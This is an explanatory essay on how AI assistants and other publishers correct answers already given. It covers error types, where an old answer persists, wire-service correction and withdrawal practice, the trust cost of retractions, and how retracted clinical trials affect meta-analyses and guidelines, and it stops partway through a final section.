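# How deployed AI systems should correct answers they have already given

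## What it means to correct an answer already given

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT questions, then act on the answers, save them or send them to others. Some of those answers are false, and others are correct when given but go out of date. Correcting an answer already given means giving a better one to the next person who asks, and also dealing with the mistaken beliefs the old answer left people with, the copies in their inboxes and the assistant's own records of it.

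Scientific journals and auditors have written rules for correcting their own mistakes, but it is less clear how far those rules suit an AI assistant. An assistant's mistake usually appears in one person's private conversation, so outsiders are unlikely to find it and complain, as they could with a mistake in a published journal.

The stakes are clearest in health. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for the Pew Research Center report *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. They found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes and 22% use them for information about treatments. Of those who use chatbots for health, 47% find the information extremely or very helpful, and only 5% find it of little or no help.

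Suppose a patient asks an assistant about a dietary supplement in March. The assistant replies that a clinical trial supports it, which is a fair description of a published paper at the time. The patient saves the answer and emails it to a relative, and the assistant stores a note about the trial for later conversations. In June the journal retracts the paper, giving public notice that nobody should rely on it any longer.

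The patient and the supplement are invented, but the sequence of events is realistic. In March 2024 the journal *BMJ Nutrition, Prevention & Health* published a small trial that reported weight loss in overweight teenagers and young adults who took apple cider vinegar. After critics pointed out errors, statistical experts examined the study for BMJ Group, the journal's co-owner. They could not replicate the results and found irregularities in the data. Retraction Watch's *Study on apple cider vinegar for weight loss retracted* (2025) reports that the study was retracted on 23 September 2025, more than a year after critics first pointed out some of the errors, and that media coverage was still citing it. For about eighteen months, an assistant could accurately have told users that a journal had published a trial reporting weight loss from the vinegar.

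### Four situations

An answer may need correcting for different reasons, and the wording of an honest correction depends on the reason.

| Situation | In the supplement example | What the patient should now hear |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The trial found no benefit, and the assistant misreported it | The March answer was false when given |
| Superseded information | The recommended dose changed in May | The answer was right in March and no longer holds |
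| Retracted source | The journal retracted the trial in June | The trial no longer counts as evidence |
| Disagreeing sources | One trial found a benefit and another found none | The evidence is divided |

Logicians have long separated errors from superseded information. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon distinguish updates from revisions. An update records a change in the world, such as a firm raising Joe's salary by 5%, while a revision incorporates new information about a world that has stayed the same. The difference determines which earlier records need correcting. If Joe gets his rise in June, his March payslip is still right. But if the payroll office discovers in June that it has had his salary wrong, every payslip since the mistake needs correcting. Katsuno and Mendelzon argue that the standard rationality rules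 for revising beliefs need drastic changes before they describe updates, so a system that handles every new fact in the same way is likely to mishandle some of them.

Auditors similarly sort cases by date. *AS 2905*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, applies when an auditor learns of facts that existed on the date of the audit report and would have affected it. Later events at the company do not make the report wrong.

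A retraction fits neither description neatly. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which sets guidelines for journals, describes it as a way of alerting readers to articles so flawed that their findings "cannot be relied upon", as quoted in the publisher MDPI's *Amending the Scientific Record*. The supplement may still work, but the patient has lost a reason to think so. The data were already flawed in March, though the official record did not change until June. "A trial supports this" was accurate as a report of the literature but worthless as a guide to the supplement. So it seems best to treat retraction as a separate situation and tell the patient what happened to the source. A journal can also publish an expression of concern, a formal warning short of retraction, so a paper can be under suspicion for months before anyone decides whether to retract it. Retraction Watch's *New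 COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE has issued separate guidance on these warnings.

When sources disagree, the earlier answer may not have contained anything false. If the unfavourable trial came out in May, the March answer was fair when the assistant gave it but is now out of date. If both trials were available in March and the assistant mentioned only the favourable one, the answer was one-sided from the start.

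### Where the answer persists

By June the March answer exists in several places, and no one person controls them all. Some of these places are inside the assistant. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory research, distinguishes between the knowledge inside a model, the text the model is currently working on, and external stores that a system fetches information from.

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, which are numbers set during training. The weights contain no entry for the trial that an engineer could find and delete. If the training text included the paper, the weights may hold some trace of it, and ordinary conversations do not remove that trace. A developer can train a new model or try to edit the single fact. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) sets out three tests for such an edit. The model must give the new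 answer to the question itself (reliability) and to rewordings of it (generality), and it must answer unrelated questions as before (locality).

A model may give an outdated answer even when it has learned the newer fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four models on questions about who holds a given position. When a model gave an outdated answer but had demonstrably learned the newer fact, putting a date in front of the question brought out the newer fact in 61–81% of cases.

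The context is the text available to a model when it answers, namely the conversation so far and any documents supplied. A new conversation starts without the old one's text, but if the patient keeps one conversation open from March to June, the old answer is normally still in the context. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues planted wrong answers in conversations, either as the user's suggestion or as the assistant's own earlier reply, and then posed the problem again. Performance dropped by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding, even in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, strong models that newer ones have since overtaken. As the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five, performance fell by a further 14% or more. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that performance on mathematics problems partly recovered when the experimenters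 left the assistant's earlier replies out of the context. The size of the effect for a question about a supplement is a guess, but the patient may well do better to open a new conversation in June than to ask again in the old one.

Retrieval means fetching documents when a question is asked and placing them in the context. It is the quickest way to deliver a correction, since an assistant that searches the web in June can find the retraction notice without any change to its weights. It can still fail, because models do not always follow a document that contradicts what they learned. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text is less likely to override a fact that changes regularly than one that never changes, even though the changeable facts most need updating.

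The fetched page may also be a copy of the old answer. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes search engines and retrieval systems that increasingly draw on text from language models, and *RAG Collapse* (2026) also states that AI systems are already retrieving AI-generated content. If somebody posted the March answer on a wellness site, the system could retrieve it in June as an apparently independent source. It is hard to say how often this happens. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) notes that earlier audits of AI search engines had not examined whether the cited pages were AI-written.

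Agent memory consists of notes that an AI system stores and reads back in later sessions. Such memory, kept outside the weights, is usually readable and easy to update, according to the survey *Learning to Remember* (2026), though its value depends heavily on how well the system builds and searches it. The note about the trial is therefore among the easier things to fix, provided that someone knows it is there. A ChatGPT user can tell the assistant that a remembered detail is wrong or outdated, as OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains. But ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from the chat history, so deleting the March chat does not automatically delete the note. If the user deletes only the note, ChatGPT may still consult the March chat, depending on the user's settings. An uncorrected note becomes stale when events make it wrong and the system keeps storing it. Ding, Nannapaneni and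 colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because it "retrieves more strongly".

Downstream copies are texts, records or decisions outside the assistant that reused the original answer and do not change when someone corrects it, such as the email to the relative. A shared link can be one too. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a link from a personal account shows the conversation as it stood when the user created or last updated the link. If the assistant corrected itself in the same conversation in June, the relative would still see the March text until the patient updated the link. A relative who had continued the shared conversation would have a separate private copy, which would remain even if the patient deleted the link. If the developer released a new model with no trace of the trial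 in its weights, the email, the link and the stored note would not change.

People who have read and understood a correction may still be influenced by their memory of the original claim, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. A chatbot's conversational manner may strengthen that first impression. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Liao and Sundar in which users trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when it gave information that the researchers called "ridiculously wrong".

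### Noticing, repairing and telling

Somebody has to notice the June retraction, correct the work the assistant has based on the trial, and tell the people who relied on the answer. These are separate tasks, and one can succeed while the others fail.

Even professionals can be slow to notice errors. COPE wants journals to publish notices as soon as possible, yet the vinegar retraction took more than a year. The model is unlikely to help much. Research reviewed in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) indicates that language models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback, but can often fix an error once someone has shown them where it is. A retraction is even harder for the model to detect from the conversation alone, because it is published elsewhere and nothing in the March conversation looks wrong.

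Under the PCAOB standard, auditors have no duty to make further inquiries after the date of their report unless new information comes to their attention. They must then establish, as soon as practicable, whether the information is reliable and whether the facts existed at the date of the report. This limit makes sense where checking takes skilled people a long time, but less sense for software that could compare the papers it has cited with a list of retractions every night.

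Repairing means correcting both the stored note and anything the assistant has derived from it, such as a shopping list that includes the supplement. Few systems seem ready for this. Of the 435 works on AI agents that Ding and colleagues classified, only 27 offered any way to undo the effects of a bad record.

To tell the people who relied on an answer that it was wrong, one has to know who they are. Under the auditing standard, an auditor who concludes that people are still relying on a faulty report, and would care about the new facts, advises the client company to inform them. If the company refuses, the auditor notifies its board, the regulators and each person known to be relying on the report. The auditor does not have the names of investors at large, so notifying the regulator is usually the only practical way to reach them. Similarly, the company behind the assistant can tell the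 patient, who has an account, but does not know that the relative exists. It also has no obvious counterpart to the regulator through which to reach such a person.

### Correction on request and correction notices

The patient could learn of the retraction by asking the assistant again. This is correction on request, which reaches people only if they return. A correction notice is a message sent unasked to people known to have received the earlier version. Better search and newer models improve correction on request, but they don't help a patient who never returns. The patient has little reason to return because, as far as they know, the matter was settled in March.

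A silent edit, which changes a published text or a system's answers without any notice, gives earlier readers even less information. In January 2026 Google removed some of the AI-written health summaries from its search results after the Guardian found misleading ones, including one on normal ranges for liver blood tests. According to The Independent, experts had warned that seriously ill people could think their results were normal and skip follow-up appointments. Google told the Guardian that it does not comment on individual removals, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026). Newspapers made this removal public, so it was not wholly silent, but someone who had read the summary and cancelled an appointment could not tell from its absence that it had been misleading.

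Zotero, a program in which researchers keep and cite papers, already provides working correction notices. Zotero's *Retracted item notifications with Retraction Watch integration* describes how the program checks each user's library against Retraction Watch's retraction database, flags retracted papers, and warns a user who tries to cite one. If a paper is retracted after the user has cited it, the warning appears the next time the user updates the document's citations. To protect privacy, the program on the user's computer reduces each paper's identifier to a partial code that hundreds or thousands of publications could share, fetches the retractions that might match, and makes the final comparison locally, without revealing to Zotero's servers which papers the user holds.

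An assistant that stored the identifiers of the papers behind its answers could probably work the same way, with the same gaps. Zotero's check covers only papers with a standard identifier, about three quarters of the database, and the University of Pittsburgh cautions that a retraction sometimes takes weeks to enter the database. Such a system couldn't match a retraction to an answer that cited no paper. It also has no access to the relative's email, so the relative will hear of the retraction only if the patient passes the notice on.

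## News agencies: correcting a story that other outlets have copied

News agencies have long experience of correcting text they no longer control. An agency such as the Associated Press (AP) or Reuters sends its stories over a data feed, known as the wire, to newspapers, broadcasters, websites and other subscribers. Reuters also sends them to traders' screens. According to Poynter (2018), a journalism school's news site, subscribers usually paste the text into their own publishing systems, edit it and run it, which creates a downstream copy.

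A news agency can send its subscribers a correction through the same feed that carried the story, but it does not know who read the story on a subscriber's site. An AI company is in a similar position with the patient and the relative, so the agencies' record is some guide to how far a correction spreads after it is sent.

### What Reuters and AP send to subscribers

Reuters's 2008 handbook sets out a separate form for each kind of follow-up message. A later version of the rules, which Reuters filed with a network of fact-checkers, keeps the same forms.

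| Form | When Reuters uses it | What it signals |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A factual error changes the story's meaning or undermines its credibility | The earlier version was wrong on a point that matters |
| Refile | A typing mistake or similar slip would not affect anyone's understanding or investment decisions | The earlier version was safe to rely on |
| Withdrawal, or "kill" | The story is totally wrong, or too flawed to correct | Nobody should use the story |
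| Update | There is news to add | The earlier version was right as far as it went |
| Repeat | The same text needs wider distribution or a technical fix | The text is unchanged |

A one-word slip can call for either a correction or a refile. Reuters issues a correction if a court report leaves the "not" out of "not guilty", but a refile is enough if the report leaves "executive" out of a job title. Editors in doubt should use a correction.

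A corrected story normally keeps the original's story number, so the new text replaces the old on customers' screens. Its headline includes the word "CORRECTED", and a line at the top states what was wrong. The next update must take a new number, because reusing the old one would overwrite the correction. A trader who had read the faulty version but missed the correction would then see no sign of the mistake.

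Reuters forbids its staff to use an update to overwrite an error. Readers take an update to mean that events have moved on, so they would mistake a hidden error for information that had gone out of date. A journalist who publishes a wrong share price must issue a correction, but an update is enough if the price moved slightly while the journalist was filing the story. The difference matters to a trader, who may want to reverse a purchase based on a wrong price. Staff also may not quietly drop a faulty quotation from the next update.

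Reuters also labels corrections of mistakes that came from its source. When a ministry or company admits that it supplied a wrong figure, Reuters adds the word "OFFICIAL" to the correction so that subscribers know who was responsible. An assistant that accurately described a trial report that the journal later retracted is in much the same position, and it could use the same wording.

If editors suspect a story is wrong but can't yet confirm it, they send subscribers an advisory that they are checking it, much as a journal might publish an expression of concern. Subscribers can then hold the story while the agency checks. In the handbook's invented example, an agency reports that a president has been badly hurt in a car crash, then hears that the president may not have been in the car.

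AP puts more emphasis on labeling corrections. Its *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) requires that "a correction must always be labeled a correction" and bans euphemisms such as "recasts", "clarifies" and "minor edits" for fixing a factual error. AP tells subscribers' editors about the correction in notes and metadata, and tells readers in a visible place, such as the foot of the story. If the error dates from a previous day, AP asks subscribers that published the error to carry the correction too.

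### Withdrawing a story

On 13 April 2011 AP reported that General Electric (GE), under criticism for how little tax it paid, would repay a $3.2 billion refund to the US Treasury. The story was based on a fake press release, posted on a website whose address differed by one letter from that of GE's real news site. AP withdrew the story 35 minutes after running it, as Memmott reported in *AP Kills Story Based On Fake Press Release About GE's Taxes* for the US broadcaster NPR.

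In its notice, reproduced by Romenesko (2011), AP told editors not to use the story, with the words "A kill is mandatory." AP also gave them a short statement they could publish, which said that it had withdrawn the story because GE said the press release was a hoax. Editors who had already run the story therefore had an order to remove it and a statement to run in its place.

The notice was fast and clear, but subscribers still had to act on it. By then the story had circulated widely, including on Forbes and Yahoo News, according to iMediaEthics' *AP, Dow Jones Duped by Fake GE Press Release*. Dow Jones, another news service, had fallen for the same hoax, and AP's notice did not cover its version. The notice also repeated a doubtful premise by referring to GE's "entire $3.2 billion tax refund". Memmott pointed out that The Washington Post and the investigative newsroom ProPublica had found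 a week earlier that GE would get no refund on its 2010 taxes.

Three months later Reuters had to withdraw a column by David Cay Johnston, who had wrongly written that the media company News Corp. had received billions in tax refunds. Poynter (2011) describes what happened. Reuters posted an advisory that it had withdrawn the column, but left the column online for another couple of hours before removing it. Old links then led to a "page not found" error, even after Johnston explained the mistake in a new column that evening. The original had been online for more than a day, and NPR had interviewed Johnston about the supposed refunds. NPR corrected its own report by bringing him back on air to explain the mistake.

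James Ledbetter, the editor responsible for opinion columns, told Poynter that Reuters would handle such cases differently in future. It would put a notice at the top of the faulty article when the advisory went out, strike through the incorrect passage and leave the page online. Ledbetter said Reuters had no procedure for taking down a web page because for most of its history as a wire service "there was nothing to take down". He thought removing the page would be not fully transparent and open to abuse.

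Keeping the page also preserves readers' comments, which might have helped here. Soon after the column appeared, a reader commented that Johnston had misread the company's documents, and nobody at Reuters noticed. Reuters' *Standards & Values* now requires staff to promptly investigate complaints from any source.

The new policy did not cover wire stories that Reuters's website posted automatically. Staff could not edit those pages, so they would go on deleting any that contained a substantial error. Under the later wire rules, Reuters still deletes withdrawn stories from subscribers' screens and issues an advisory giving the reason, and its online desk asks website customers to remove their copies.

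AP came to favour deletion on Twitter, where a post can keep spreading without its context. It had hesitated because deleting a tweet seemed "akin to retroactively editing a conversation", according to its head of standards (Daniszewski, *Statement on why AP deletes Clinton tweet*). In 2016, after two weeks of criticism over a misleading tweet about Hillary Clinton's meetings, AP made it mandatory to remove faulty tweets. It now explains each removal in a separate tweet and usually posts a replacement.

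Marking the old text and deleting it with an explanation are both defensible because earlier readers can find out what happened, which they can't do after a silent edit. The Online News Association's *Corrections*, an ethics guide for journalists, warns that deleting a wrong tweet without explanation does not acknowledge the error and can leave the misinformation to spread. It also describes criticism of The New York Times for changing a prominent breaking story without telling readers at the time.

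Reuters applies a similar principle even to accurate text. If it accidentally releases figures before the agreed time, staff must leave them up, because deleting them would favour the clients who had already read them. Silently fixing an AI assistant likewise favours users who ask after the fix over those who asked before.

### Copies that nobody corrects

In July 2017 AP reported that attackers had beaten a Ukrainian journalist, Volodymyr Volovodyuk, to death. He had survived, and AP corrected the story six days later. When Poynter checked in March 2018, the original was still on the websites of The Seattle Times, ABC News and Fox News, among others.

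AP issued 149 corrections between 20 January and 19 February 2018, about five a day, while publishing some 2,000 stories a day. Poynter found uncorrected versions of more than half of the 149 stories still online elsewhere, including on the sites of CBS News and the Chicago Tribune. Prompt, well-labelled corrections from a large agency therefore often failed to reach the copies. Poynter counted stories with at least one uncorrected copy, so its figure does not show what share of all copies subscribers had corrected, or how often copies go uncorrected in 2026.

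Poynter's explanation is that pasted text has no connection to its source. It proposed that subscribers embed wire stories in their pages, as they would a YouTube video, so that a change to AP's text would appear everywhere at once. But subscribers could not then adapt the story, and the method would not work in print or on air, as AP's John Daniszewski pointed out. A simpler version would add code to each story that checks a central server and displays a warning if the agency has issued a correction. Poynter also wanted a standard way for subscribers and readers to report suspected errors to the agency.

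News feeds already carry some of the signals that such a system would need. The IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, defines machine-readable labels for a story's status in *Publishing Status (G2)*, including "usable", "withheld" and "canceled". Under an older IPTC definition of "canceled", a publisher that has already run the item must withdraw or retract it immediately. A customer's forum post, *Technical questions regarding News API integration*, cites a user guide under which companies that redistribute Reuters news must remove every version of a cancelled story from their websites and caches. These labels can help only if the subscriber's system records which feed item a published article came from, and pasting the text can easily break that link.

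AP believes it must issue corrections promptly and subscribers must then apply them. Daniszewski told Poynter that outlets that care about accuracy have a responsibility to get the correction to anyone who saw or used the original story. This division of labour is sensible because only The Seattle Times, for example, can edit the stories it publishes. But readers then depend on every outlet in the chain to act, and AP may never learn which ones have not.

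By the same reasoning, when an AI assistant fetches a wire story and repeats it, its operator takes on a subscriber's responsibility. The assistant may well have fetched one of the faulty copies from a local broadcaster's site while the corrected text was available from AP.

### How many newspaper errors are corrected at all

All of this assumes that somebody has admitted the mistake, which newspapers rarely did when Scott Maier of the University of Oregon studied them in the 2000s. Maier sent questionnaires to sources for 3,600 articles, asking whether the articles were accurate, and about 70% replied. They reported 2,615 factual errors, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error*, and no newspaper had corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed articles. Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007) gives a smaller number of errors, 1,220, but a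 similarly low correction rate of about 2% across ten newspapers, with none reaching 5%.

Some of the uncorrected errors were probably trivial, and Maier accepted that correcting every one may not be desirable. The newspapers can't have known about most of them, because few of the sources had complained. But only four of the 130 sources who asked for a correction got one. Maier later described how the ombudsman of The Washington Post had discovered a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, some of them years old.

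These studies date from when print still dominated. Editors can now fix a web page in minutes, so the rate may have improved. Poynter's 2018 count is more recent, but it can't show whether it has, because it started with errors that AP had already corrected. Maier's work does show that a low number of published corrections is poor evidence of accuracy.

### The trust cost of admitting error

One reason to keep quiet about an error is the fear of losing readers' trust. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) tested whether that fear is justified. They recruited US participants online and analysed the answers of the 2,862 who passed an attention check.

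Each participant first read an imitation Twitter feed. One tweet, attributed to the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC), reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for the terrorist group ISIS. The tweet was based on a real story that the CBC and The New York Times had both retracted. Participants rated the claim's accuracy and their trust in the CBC. They then read a second feed, which contained a retraction from the CBC, a tweet from a critic asking why the outlets had relied on such an unreliable source, both in either order, or neither. Finally, they rated the claim and the CBC again.

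The table shows the effects relative to the group that saw neither message. Both scales run from 1 to 4, and a higher belief score means the participant doubted the false claim more.

| Message in the second feed | Accuracy of belief | Trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Critic's question | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Both, retraction first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Both, critic first | +0.57 | −0.14 |

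The retraction worked well. Of the participants who saw only the retraction, 19.0% still thought the claim somewhat or very accurate, compared with 53.2% of those who saw only the critic's tweet and 63.3% of those who saw neither. Adding the critic's tweet weakened the retraction, perhaps because it confused people, although Freitag and colleagues had expected the two messages together to work best.

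The retraction reduced trust slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations, compared with an effect of 0.91 standard deviations on belief. The experiment used one little-known story and an outlet unfamiliar to most Americans, and it did not follow people over time, so a well-known organisation could lose more or less trust. The effects may also differ between a broadcaster and a chatbot that corrects itself.

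Brendan Nyhan, who led the research, argues in Nieman Lab's *The corrections dilemma* (2023) that an outlet gains nothing by leaving others to point out its error, because "you're going to take the hit anyway". The figures only partly support this. If nobody else questioned the story, trust in the CBC did not fall when it stayed silent, but fell by 0.11 points when it retracted the story. If a critic did question it, trust fell by 0.06 points when the CBC stayed silent and by 0.14 or 0.17 when it retracted. On trust alone, the CBC would have done better to say nothing in either case. A critic who proved the story false, or showed that the CBC had known and kept quiet, might have reduced trust more, but Freitag and colleagues did not test that.

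The case for admitting error therefore rests mainly on the benefit to readers. The gain in accurate belief is over seven times the loss in trust, but that gives an organisation little reason to admit error, because its readers get the gain while the organisation loses trust. Dan Gillmor, a co-author who wrote the Nieman Lab article, had expected corrections to increase trust and was disappointed by the result. He still concludes that journalists should accept a short-term loss of credibility, since their first aim should be a correctly informed audience.

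The loss of trust may also be deserved. Someone who learns that the CBC relied on an unreliable source has learned something true about it, and a small fall in trust seems a reasonable response to one bad story. If the CBC had hidden the error, its readers would have trusted it slightly more than they should. Trust fell most among people who trusted the media most, which fits this explanation, though their trust also had further to fall.

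This defence works less well when readers compare one organisation with another. According to Silverman (2012), Maier and a co-author observed that journalists who diligently correct their errors may seem less accurate than those who never admit any. Readers who then move to an outlet that hides its mistakes are worse off. The problem is worse for AI companies, because critics seldom see their products' errors. A company that sent correction notices while its rivals made silent edits could easily look like the least reliable. Requiring every company to send such notices would remove this disadvantage.

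## Retracted clinical trials: what happens to the reviews and guidelines built on them

Researchers may use a clinical trial's figures in a review, and a committee may base treatment advice on the result. If the trial is later retracted, someone has to redo the review's calculation without it, then decide whether the advice still stands. This is harder than fixing a faulty wire story, where a newspaper editor can paste in the agency's corrected text.

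In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison. Other researchers then collect the trials on the same question in a systematic review, and often pool the results into one estimate in a meta-analysis. A committee, usually from a medical society, reads these reviews and writes a clinical guideline on what doctors should recommend. A doctor who follows the guideline may never have heard of the trials behind it.

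A meta-analysis gives precise trials more weight than imprecise ones. In one standard method, a trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, which measures how far chance could have shifted the result. Suppose reviewers pool three invented trials of the patient's supplement:

| Trial | Extra weight lost, compared with placebo | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 kg | 1.0 | 1 |
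| B | 0.0 kg | 0.5 | 4 |
| C | +2.0 kg | 0.5 | 4 |

The pooled result is (1 × −1.0 + 4 × 0.0 + 4 × 2.0) ÷ 9, or 0.78 kg of extra weight loss. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 0.12 to 1.43 kg. Because the range excludes zero, reviewers would call the benefit statistically significant. If a journal then retracts trial C, pooling the other two trials gives −1.0 ÷ 5, or −0.2 kg, with an interval from −1.08 to 0.68 kg. The estimate no longer shows a benefit and slightly favours the placebo.

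*Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2014 review that compared two fertility drugs, letrozole and clomiphene, by the number of dominant follicles that women developed. Four trials together showed no clear difference (−0.40, with an interval from −1.68 to 0.89). Without the one retracted trial, women on letrozole had slightly more follicles (0.20, from 0.17 to 0.23). A 2019 infertility guideline that drew on the review advised against offering letrozole's class of drugs alone, because they had no benefit over clomiphene. The new figure gives the guideline committee a reason to reconsider that advice, but doesn't prove it wrong, since more follicles do not necessarily mean more births.

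### How VITALITY followed the trials

The letrozole case comes from VITALITY, a study by Xu and colleagues. They searched the Retraction Watch database up to November 2024 and found 1,330 retracted randomised trials in humans. They then screened the 82,398 citations of those trials in Google Scholar and Scopus, and identified 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one of the trials.

Sixty trained student volunteers copied out the data behind the affected meta-analyses. The researchers first recalculated each meta-analysis with all its trials, to check that they could match the published result to within about 0.01. They then recalculated it without the retracted trials. They matched the published result for 3,902 of the 4,095 eligible meta-analyses. Most of the failures came from reviews that had reported their data or methods incompletely.

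| What changed without the retracted trials | Meta-analyses | Adjusted share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 392 | 8.4% (6.8–10.1%) |
| Statistical significance | 692 | 16.0% (14.2–17.9%) |
| Either of these | 866 | 20.6% (18.5–22.8%) |
| Both of these | 218 | 3.9% (2.5–5.2%) |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 659 | 15.7% (13.5–17.9%) |

Dividing the counts by 3,902 gives higher percentages, such as 10.0% for direction and 17.7% for significance. The published percentages are lower because the researchers adjusted for overlap, since one trial can appear in many meta-analyses and one review can contain several of them.

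The effect was most likely to change direction in small meta-analyses, with odds 2.63 times as high for those with 10 trials as for those with 20 or more. Results on harms changed direction more often than results on benefits (11.6% against 8.0%), probably because side effects are rarer and fewer trials report them. In 205 of the 4,095 eligible meta-analyses, journals had retracted every trial.

Xu and colleagues then looked for guidelines that had used the 68 reviews with the most seriously altered results. They found 157 documents in English. Of these, 89 were clinical guidelines, and the rest were consensus statements, position statements and similar advice. But a guideline can use a review without using the faulty part. One review's comparison of two anti-nausea drugs lost 16 of its 19 trials, but the anaesthesia guideline that cited the review had not used that comparison. The 157 documents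 need checking, but nobody has shown how many of their recommendations would change.

Later summaries have reported some of these numbers imprecisely. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, write that the 1,330 trials contaminated 4,095 meta-analyses, but only 312 of the trials (23.5%) had been included in any of them. Their abstract also mentions "hundreds of guideline documents", when there were 157. The VITALITY abstract gives 3,902 meta-analyses because it counts only those the researchers could replicate, which came from 807 reviews, not 847. All the percentages for meta-analyses refer to this smaller set.

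The VITALITY paper's average of about 13 meta-analyses in three reviews per retracted trial covers only trials that were included in at least one meta-analysis. The paper also reports about three guidelines per seriously affected review, although 157 guidelines divided by 68 reviews is 2.3.

Removing every retracted trial is also a crude test. About a quarter of the recalculated meta-analyses contained trials that journals had retracted without citing a problem with the data. If a journal retracts a sound trial because its authors published it twice, leaving out its data altogether could make the review worse. On the other hand, VITALITY could not count flawed trials that nobody had retracted. Mo and colleagues describe an audit in which editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined patient-level data from 153 submitted trials and found false data in 44% of them.

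### Citations that continue after retraction

Of the 847 reviews in VITALITY, 324 (38%) were published after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they included. A few may have been in press at the time, but Xu and colleagues conclude that many reviewers do not routinely check for retractions.

Other researchers also rarely acknowledge retractions when they cite retracted papers. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) studied 7,813 retracted papers listed in PubMed, the US index of biomedical research. They extracted 13,252 passages, mostly single sentences, that cited one of these papers after the calendar year of its retraction. Only 722 passages, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction. Authors cited the papers in similar parts of their articles before and after retraction, which suggests that most did not know the papers had been retracted.

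Citing papers seem more likely to mention a retraction when it is well known. Hsiao and Schneider cite an earlier study of Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Between 2011 and 2018, after the full retraction, 71.7% of citations to the paper mentioned the retraction. Few trials of supplements or fertility drugs get nearly as much publicity.

Retraction reduces citations, though it's harder to say by how much. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) compared 11,788 retracted papers with others from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers. The ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after retraction and 0.47 a year later.

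A smaller study found that retractions and other warnings had almost no effect on citations. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 170 papers by one author, many of which had received such notices. Citations of papers with and without notices peaked 45 to 65 months after publication and then declined at similar rates, according to The Scientist. The notices had appeared five years after publication on average, when interest was fading anyway. Mohasel Arjomandi's result probably applies better to retractions in general because it covers far more authors and journals, but a late notice may well reduce citations less.

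Even a halved citation rate leaves many new papers citing retracted work. Mohasel Arjomandi counted 103,349 biomedical papers published between 2000 and 2023 that cited a paper retracted in an earlier year, about 0.5% of all biomedical papers from that period. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that 53% of a separate random sample of 400 retracted papers had at least one citation from a year or more after retraction. It also reports that about one in three retracted papers searched for appeared in an open collection used to train AI models.

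A paper may cite a retracted trial to criticise it or only as background, so a citation does not prove that the paper relied on the trial's findings. The same researchers tried to sort the citations by use but could confirm how only 24 were used, which is too few to give a general rate. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted results.

### Where the 5% figure comes from

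Mo and colleagues state that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. They attribute this figure to a randomised trial in which researchers emailed authors whose reviews cited retracted work, but the trial's report was quoting an early version of a separate study, which had found corrections in 6 of 130 reviews.

The final version of that separate study, published in 2022, covered more papers. Its researchers found 239 reviews and guidelines whose evidence included trials that journals later retracted. The results were later corrected or retracted in nine of the 196 reviews and two of the 43 guidelines, about 5% in each case.

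The 5% excludes another 127 reviews and guidelines that used trials, without any caution, after journals had retracted them. Their reviewers and committees had less excuse, but none issued a correction. Including them lowers the rate to 3% (11 of 366). Some of the 355 uncorrected reviews and guidelines would presumably have reached the same conclusions without the retracted trials, but their readers would still have benefited from a note saying that somebody had checked.

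Researchers tested whether emails would prompt corrections to reviews and guidelines that cited retracted trials. They took 27 retracted trials from one research group, mostly on bone disease, and found 88 reviews and guidelines that cited them. They judged that the findings of 45 would probably have to change. For 86 of the 88, they emailed the authors up to three times, attaching a copy with the retracted trials highlighted. Authors or editors replied about 44, and within a year only nine had been retracted or had a notice or letter published about them. Copying in the journal's editor made no measurable difference.

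Not knowing about the retractions was only part of the problem. Some authors said their paper was too old to reassess, or that no action was needed because the retraction came after publication. Others lacked the resources to redo the analysis. Four authors already knew about a retraction and had not told readers, and four asked the researchers what to do.

### Why the notice doesn't reach the guideline

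A PDF that a reviewer saved before the retraction is a downstream copy, so a "retracted" stamp on the publisher's website never reaches it.

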